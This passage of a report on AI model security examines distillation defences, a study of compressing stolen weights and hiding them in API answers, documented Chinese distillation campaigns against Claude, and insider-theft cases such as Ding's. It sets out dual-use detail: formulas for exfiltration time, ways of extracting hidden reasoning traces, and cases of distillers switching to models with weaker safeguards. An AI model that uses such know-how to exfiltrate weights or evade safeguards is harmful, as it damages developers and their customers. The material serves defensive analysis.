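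Dao and colleagues built the defence into the teacher through a small added component, which made generation about a fifth slower instead of more than tripling the time. The teacher's accuracy was about 79 percent, and the student's reached 47.3 percent. The student's accuracy rose to 51.8 percent when the distiller threw out the fifth of the traces that its own model scored as oddest. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that the general weakness of earlier methods is that a distiller who can spot the altered text can filter it out, and it proposes changes that are harder to notice.

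Even when changes to a model's outputs go unnoticed, their effect may not last. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. After reinforcement learning, students trained under the two weaker settings had almost caught up with a student of the undefended teacher. The strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but mostly because the teacher itself performed so badly. No company could sell such a model, and Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any would accept even the 10 percent loss.

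On this evidence, altering the text makes copying somewhat more expensive, but it also disadvantages every honest customer. Limits on who can send requests, and how many, don't have that drawback.

### Shrinking the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) studied how much a thief could shrink a model's weights before sending them out.

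Their thief has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests and can read the unencrypted weights. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief must hide pieces of the file in ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the thief controls. The chance of discovery is the same each day, and the theft fails if the defender discovers it before the last piece is out. The time it takes, in days, is:

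T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the file in bits, and c is the fraction of it left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends an average user per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the daily chance of discovery is p, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

Brown and colleagues assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights, up to 200,000 accounts, and up to a tenth of each answer available for hidden data. At those maximums, a text-only service would take 6,000 days to leak the full model, or 188 days if the thief had compressed it to 1/32 of its size. If each user also gets one image a day, the full model would take 118 days and the compressed one less than four.

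The chance of success depends just as much on p, which is assumed to be 0.1 percent a day without data from real attacks. At that rate, the 188-day theft would succeed about 83 percent of the time. At 5 percent a day, it would almost certainly fail, but the four-day theft would still succeed about 83 percent of the time.

Developers compress models for everyday use too, but the result has to run quickly. A thief can accept more damage and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small Qwen models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25:

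| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The paper's main claim, 16-fold compression with little loss, is based on the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which is closer to 14-fold. The larger model did much worse, losing 9 points at 7-fold compression and 22 at 11-fold. It also had much less further training to repair the damage, 50 million tokens against 1 billion for the smaller model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The factor of 32 in the theft scenario is larger than any compression in the table.

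Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights resembled the originals and did not test what the model could still do. Larger models may well compress better, but nobody has shown that a frontier model would still be able to work through a long task after such compression. Compression may also save a thief less than this figure implies, because developers often already serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size.

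One of the three defences the paper tests, training a model to be harder to compress, raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 percent. Another, regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, should stop a thief from fitting together pieces taken at different times, but Brown and colleagues found a way to undo much of the rearrangement.

They prefer a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second. It survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. An investigator needs the stolen weights to read the watermark, so it could help if a company released a stolen model for download, but not if an intelligence service kept its copy on its own machines.

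### What a limit on outbound data buys

A simpler defence is to cap how fast data can leave. A model with one trillion weights at 16 bits each is a 2-terabyte file, which takes about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. If a thief could shrink the file 16-fold, as the paper claims for its small model, sending it would take less than three hours.

| Outbound limit | Full file | File 16 times smaller |
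|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days |

To make any theft take at least 30 days, a lab would need to limit transfers to about 6 megabits per second for the full file and about 0.4 for the compressed one. The delay helps only if someone is likely to notice the theft in that time.

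A cap on the service's total outgoing traffic would do little to prevent theft, because legitimate customers need bandwidth too. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That comes to 24 trillion bits a day (about 280 megabits per second), which is more than the size of the whole model. But if the traffic were spread over, say, a thousand servers, each would need only about 0.28 megabits per second. Capped at that rate, one server would take six weeks to send out even the compressed file. Images, audio and video would require much looser limits, unless separate machines produced them.

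These calculations don't apply to a thief inside the building, whom Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and if the file were reduced to one-sixteenth of its size, it would fit on a memory card. An insider with permission to move weights might not have to break any limit.

### From small students to real campaigns

Most of the students in these experiments had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights, and most of the tests were mathematics problems with a single correct answer. Chinese developers train far larger models and want them to write software and carry out long tasks. The experiments also used thousands of examples, while the campaigns that American companies describe involved millions of exchanges. With more data and a better student, distillation could be more effective than it was in these experiments, or the gains could level off, as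 they did for the larger students in *Beyond Imitation*.

Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how real distillers train their models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in cheaper systems, without reproducing a leading model's full abilities. That fits the laboratory results, but it doesn't show how much of any particular Chinese model's performance came from American answers. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without those answers. Only the developer could do that, and it would have little reason to publish the result.

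The theft study begins after the break-in, so it can't show how often attackers get that far. Its results also depend heavily on an assumed rate of discovery, which can't be corrected with real data because undetected thefts leave no record.

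## What company and government records show about copying through the API

Distillation, unlike copying a file of weights, leaves requests that a provider can count. In 2026, American companies and agencies published these counts for a growing number of Chinese developers. Anthropic published the most detailed counts.

### Three campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

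MiniMax's requests focused on writing software and using tools, the skills that agents need. Moonshot wanted these skills too, along with data analysis, interpreting images and operating a computer. Later it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek sent far fewer requests but used them in more varied ways. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces the kind of training text that helped student models most in the experiments. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects. A good set of grades can be more useful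 than a much larger set of answers, so DeepSeek's small number of requests doesn't mean that it gained little.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. MiniMax must already have had software that let it switch which model it copied with little work. A company may therefore be able to start copying a new American model on the day it goes on sale, although it would still need time to train on what it collects.

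### How the requests got through, and how Anthropic traced them

The labs reached Claude through proxy resellers. A reseller runs thousands of accounts, spreads its clients' requests across them, and replaces any account that Anthropic bans. Some of the traffic goes through Anthropic's API and some through cloud companies. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

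These services, which American agencies call "transfer stations", charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic reported later that year that some of them pay with stolen credit cards or use credentials stolen from legitimate customers, which may be one reason for the low prices.

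To link accounts to a lab, Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans.

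If Anthropic read these clues correctly, they are good evidence of who sent the requests, but they don't show why. A researcher at a Chinese lab might use Claude to fix her own code, which breaks the regional ban without copying anything. Anthropic inferred the purpose from patterns in the requests. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which any business might ask for. It was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

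The February case is persuasive because the repetition and the concealment occurred together, and an honest customer has little reason to hide behind hundreds of false identities. Honest customers can also send repetitive requests in bulk, for instance to sort a large archive or test Claude on a long list of questions. Developers also authorize some distillation by others. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of adapting models to specialized fields such as the life sciences.

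### What 16 million exchanges cost

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be about seven a day, fewer than a programmer with a coding agent might send in an hour. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each.

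To estimate the cost, suppose that each answer was 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 words. The labs would then have collected 16 billion tokens. In July 2026, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable, its top generally available model, according to Fortune (2026). At that price:

16 million answers × 1,000 tokens × $50 per million tokens = $800,000

Answers of 4,000 tokens would cost $3.2 million. The February campaigns came earlier and probably used cheaper models, and resellers' discounts would have lowered the bill further. But the estimate leaves out the fee for text sent to the model, which can be large when an agent rereads long files at every step.

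Even so, $800,000 is about 1 percent of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026. Fees at this level would not deter a well-funded lab, so a provider that wants to stop distillation has to find and block the accounts doing it.

### From three labs to seven

Anthropic's next accusation was much larger. In a June letter seen by Reuters, it alleged that Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day.

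Between its first disclosure and September, Anthropic detected campaigns by seven Chinese labs. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Collecting reasoning traces to train its Qwen models |
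| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Passing customers' requests to Claude; collecting reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Passing customers' requests to Claude; collecting reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Collecting and cleaning reasoning traces |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replaying its own customers' conversations to Claude |

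The five totals add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February figure. Copying probably increased, but Anthropic had also improved its detection, and it's unclear from the totals how much each contributed to the rise. The June figure for Alibaba shouldn't be added to this sum because the periods overlap.

Several of the labs had also changed their methods. Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected customers using coding tools. Both labs kept exchanges for training.

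Relayed requests are real users' questions, so they lack the repetitive patterns that exposed the earlier campaigns. They also make the totals harder to interpret. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges it relayed, but Anthropic could not say that it saved them all, and unsaved exchanges could not be used to train Kimi. Anyone who tested a Moonshot or DeepSeek model through its maker's service at the time may have been partly testing Claude. Testers who ran the downloaded weights would not have had this problem.

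The customers apparently did not know where their data was going. One person, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of an individual in Chengdu. A DeepSeek customer's requests exposed working login details for a Russian government database. Both sets of data reached an American company, which suggests that the labs wanted Claude's answers enough to seriously risk their customers' secrets.

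Much of the effort went into extracting Claude's reasoning traces. Claude's API returns a coded reference in place of the full trace, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn that reference back into text. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would reveal the reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since added further protections and now sometimes asks suspicious customers to prove their identity.

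Zhipu had less success when it tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards weakened the results so much that Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. So stronger safeguards at one company may only lead distillers to copy another company's models instead.

SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The provider's logs record only the original users of such conversations, because the copying happens after the text has left its servers. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect customers' exchanges with them. That inference is reasonable, though MiniMax could simply be reselling access to make money.

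The campaigns that Anthropic found all targeted publicly available models. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. A rival that wanted those models would need to get access from an approved user or steal the weights.

### What OpenAI, Google and the US government reported

OpenAI and Google also disclosed distillation attacks in February, according to Lawfare, and Google described one that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, blamed firms based in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

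The White House took up the accusation in a memorandum in April. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026) published joint advisory AA26-251A, which accuses six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The entry for Z.ai relies on the summary by Stan (2026) in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

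| Company | Period | American models | What the company allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | Step 4 |
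| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Reasoning |

Five of the six also appear among Anthropic's seven. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only in Anthropic's report.

The two accounts are only partly independent. According to SecureWorld's summary, the agencies repeat the story of MiniMax's 24-hour switch and cite industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. But they also give details about OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models that the companies had not published, so they probably had other sources too.

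Parts of the advisory look careless. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek later released updates to V3, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. The list of 18 models for Moonshot counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that people can use without an OpenAI account.

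Some of these may be editing mistakes, and they don't undermine the central allegation, but they make it unwise to rely on any single entry. The most consequential entry is the claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had made the same accusation on 22 July, six days after K3's release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. Anthropic found that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus. The government may have better information, but it has not published any.

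The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. This evidence shows that the companies valued answers from American models, but it doesn't establish how much worse their own models would have been without them.

The agencies also wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them, and SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that it did.

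The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, which they do not estimate. If DeepSeek had bought ten billion tokens at Fable's July 2026 price, it would have paid $500,000, adding less than a tenth to the $5.6 million. The larger saving would come from not having to repeat research and training that American companies had already paid for.

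Among other measures, the agencies advise providers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers. SecureWorld reports that providers would not tell these customers, because a distiller who knew could work around the change. Heavy use is hard to tell from distillation, so honest customers with no connection to China could also get worse answers without knowing it.

### What Chinese documents show

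All the evidence so far comes from the accusers' side. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Its review, which AsiaOne published in November, is valuable because Chinese institutions wrote the documents.

In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. The plans helped to train a smaller model to organise such work. Other records show Chinese companies building software to automate distillation and employing specialists to prepare the training material.

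A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that copying is appealing because a team can pay once for an expensive American model's answer to a hard question, then train on it repeatedly.

Chinese military researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for defence work, according to an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 of their papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

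These documents leave little doubt that Chinese researchers train models on American models' answers and that some discuss it openly. But a published paper about GPT-4o is not evidence of a covert campaign against Claude, and researchers in many countries do similar work. The documents don't confirm Anthropic's totals and contain little information about how the leading labs trained their newest models.

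Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but they do not instruct companies to distil American models. This fits the agencies' word "awareness" but does not support a stronger claim about the government's role.

### How China replied

The day after the advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on Washington to stop its "unfounded accusations and smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that she did not address the allegations against specific companies or the description of how they disguised their requests. Stan also knew of no detailed public rebuttal from the companies. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its published research.

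A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called US distillation allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

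Chen and Li also object that the advisory contained no evidence. It gave a good deal of detail, but outsiders cannot check it against any logs. Publishing the logs would expose customers' data and help distillers avoid detection, which is an innocent reason to withhold them. An independent auditor could still examine a sample in confidence and report whether it supported the attribution.

China's Ministry of Commerce had made a similar argument in July, after the accusation about Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but said distillation was widespread in both countries. Both statements could be true, but if distillation is that common, it would be surprising if Chinese companies had not distilled the strongest models.

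The charge of a double standard has some basis. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In one known case, reported by Fortune, the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. However, Kimi is an open-weight model, so nobody needs false identities to use it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American labs also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over the use of their work as training data.

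In private, Chinese officials were slightly more accommodating. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but was open to acting in cases of actual theft, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. It made no concrete commitments.

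### How much the copying helped

Anthropic has reasons to stress how much distillation helps Chinese labs. In its February disclosure, it argued that rapid Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models and that distillation therefore strengthened the case for chip export restrictions, a policy Anthropic already supported. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that in June Anthropic asked the government for help against Alibaba and other Chinese companies. But a company that plans to sell shares also has a reason to play down copying, because investors may doubt the value of a lead that rivals can copy. Osmonbekov raised this question about Anthropic's plans to go public. These interests are a reason to treat Anthropic's wider conclusions with caution, but a weaker reason to think it invented the campaigns.

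A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a company learned from them. In the experiments described earlier, Huang and colleagues changed a large Qwen model's behaviour with about 5,000 distilled answers, so even the 100,000 queries in Google's case could have been useful. By contrast, Zhipu used most of its more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba's total is more than ten times MiniMax's in February, but Alibaba didn't necessarily learn ten times as much.

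Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected. It also found that the student model could become more capable in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about them. This is the most direct evidence from a frontier developer, but Anthropic published the claim without scores or a description of the student model, so outsiders can't tell whether a strong Chinese model would gain as much.

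Kratsios argued in April that models built this way might not keep their abilities as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had similarly warned in 2024 that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Cutting off access should slow Chinese developers noticeably if distillation is the core of their development, as the American agencies say, but they should keep much of their pace if it is one factor among several.

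## What court cases and known breaches show about insiders

The public record of insider theft consists of a few separate cases, while providers can count distillation requests by the million. The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential documents and founded a company in China while still working there. Both sides argued over the evidence in open court, so outsiders can check it far better than they can check Anthropic's logs of distillation requests.

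### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that makes the graphics processing units (GPUs) in its data centres run efficiently. GPUs are the chips most AI developers use. The job gave him permission to read about the hardware, the software that controls it and the models that run on it, so he did not have to break into anything. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which gives the prosecution's account, dates his first upload of confidential files to a personal cloud account to 21 May 2022 and his last in that series to 2 May 2023. Before uploading the text, he passed it through an ordinary program on his work laptop, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

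The documents covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and of its GPU systems. They also covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the charges consisted of model weights. The documents could have helped a company build a data centre for training AI, but the company would still have had to obtain the chips and train a model.

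Published totals differ because sources count different sets of documents. The government put the whole collection at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors called 105 of those documents trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably refers to those 105 documents.

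Even the full collection was tiny compared with a frontier model, so defences that watch for large transfers would not have helped. At a generous 100 kilobytes a page, 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes. An outbound limit of 1 megabit per second would delay those pages by about three hours, compared with 185 days for a 2-terabyte file of weights.

### The two Chinese companies

Three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young Chinese company, wrote to Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. While in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, Ding joined meetings with Rongshu's potential investors.

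By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and was running it as chief executive. Zhisuan planned to offer software for managing large groups of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. In one document, the company mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Bloomberg Government reported that Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could do this. He did not tell Google about either company.

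This case fits the self-interested employee category introduced earlier. Prosecutors presented evidence of a job offer, a start-up and a search for investors, but none of a handler or payment from an intelligence service.

### How Google found out

Google first noticed a problem in early December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told a Google investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave the company. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the files he had taken in 2022 and 2023, and he did not mention them. He resigned on 26 December.

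Around 29 December 2023, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access and searched his past network activity, and only then found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

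According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google logged file transfers, compared where staff badged in with where they logged on, and restricted the most sensitive documents to people who needed them. But Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently.

The jury must have thought Google's precautions reasonable, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. Meeting that legal standard is much easier than stopping a determined insider. Google used its logs to reconstruct the theft quickly once it had a reason to investigate one man, but the logs had not led it to suspect him while he was copying.

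### From fourteen convictions to seven

Prosecutors charged Ding twice for each of the seven categories of documents, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. Economic espionage is harder to prove because prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. When Ding tried to have the case dismissed before trial, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the foreign government need not have arranged the theft, Courthouse News reported.

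On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. To show a link to the state, prosecutors relied on his plans to work with two government-controlled entities and on his application to a "talent plan" in Shanghai. The Chinese government sponsors such programmes to attract skilled people from abroad. In his application, Ding promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

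Chhabria left Ding's theft convictions in place. In an order of 29 June, he refused a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage convictions failed largely because prosecutors had based the theft on the uploads, which ended in spring 2023, while their evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state came from that autumn. After the trial, they argued that he had intended this from the start, and that he continued the same crime in December 2023 by downloading the documents to his own computer. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury the download was a theft.

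On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. According to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Ding had by late 2023 developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

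On 1 September, the former Google engineer was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. The 10- or 15-year prison terms often mentioned in reports from January were the maximums for a single count.

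As of December 2026, Ding stands convicted of stealing trade secrets but not of espionage, because the judge threw out the jury's espionage verdicts. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A higher court could restore the espionage verdicts.

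### Whether China gained anything

The verdict establishes that Ding took the documents, but not that anyone else received them. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, while prosecutors argued that the documents would have let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Both claims could be true, since Google and the FBI intervened only about seven months after he founded Zhisuan.

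The US government has treated the Chinese companies as beneficiaries anyway. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan) and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. Officials can impose sanctions without persuading a jury, so the sanctions add little to what the trial proved. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

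The case is therefore good evidence about how easily an employee can copy know-how, but it is little help in estimating how much stolen know-how speeds up Chinese AI.

### Departing staff, suppliers and false identities

Staff also take secrets to American employers. In a case that involved no foreign state, Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to found a start-up, which Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, a longer term than Ding's. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

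In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models. The complaint gives only xAI's side, and it involves a commercial rival rather than a foreign government. Such suits are also an uncertain guide to how much theft occurs, because a company may sue partly to discourage other staff from leaving, or may decline to sue over a real theft to avoid embarrassment.

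The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, but a thief who reads such discussions learns some of what a recruited insider could reveal. Executives told staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Outsiders therefore could not check that belief at the time.

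Intruders can also reach a lab's data through its suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had broken into Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, and taken the names, email addresses and similar details of some API customers. The intruder did not get any models, API requests or passwords. A customer list is worth far less than a training method, but it could help someone write convincing phishing messages to a lab's users.

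The clearest public example of deceptive hiring comes from outside the AI labs. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 caught him because its software detected malware on the laptop it had just sent him, and it reported that he had taken no data. North Korea uses such workers mainly to earn wages, so this was not an attempt to copy a frontier model. But he was a state-backed plant who passed vetting, an attack that the experts RAND consulted had rated as moderately feasible for a leading state.

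Of these incidents, only the North Korean one has a well-supported link to a state. The claim that Ding was linked to the Chinese state failed in court. In every case where something valuable left the company, it was know-how or customer data.

Revell (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that US officials suspect a Chinese intelligence asset met Huang several times. This is unproved, and it concerns a chip maker, not a lab with frontier weights.

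### What Congress heard in July 2026

Several former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that AI companies had become leading targets. The hearing was about threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, argued that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

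H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, thought American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. He said that after 2001 the government moved people and money into fighting terrorism at the expense of tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, pointed out that the targets now include many private companies, and that AI can help detect human spying as well as hacking. Defense One reports that the White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research.

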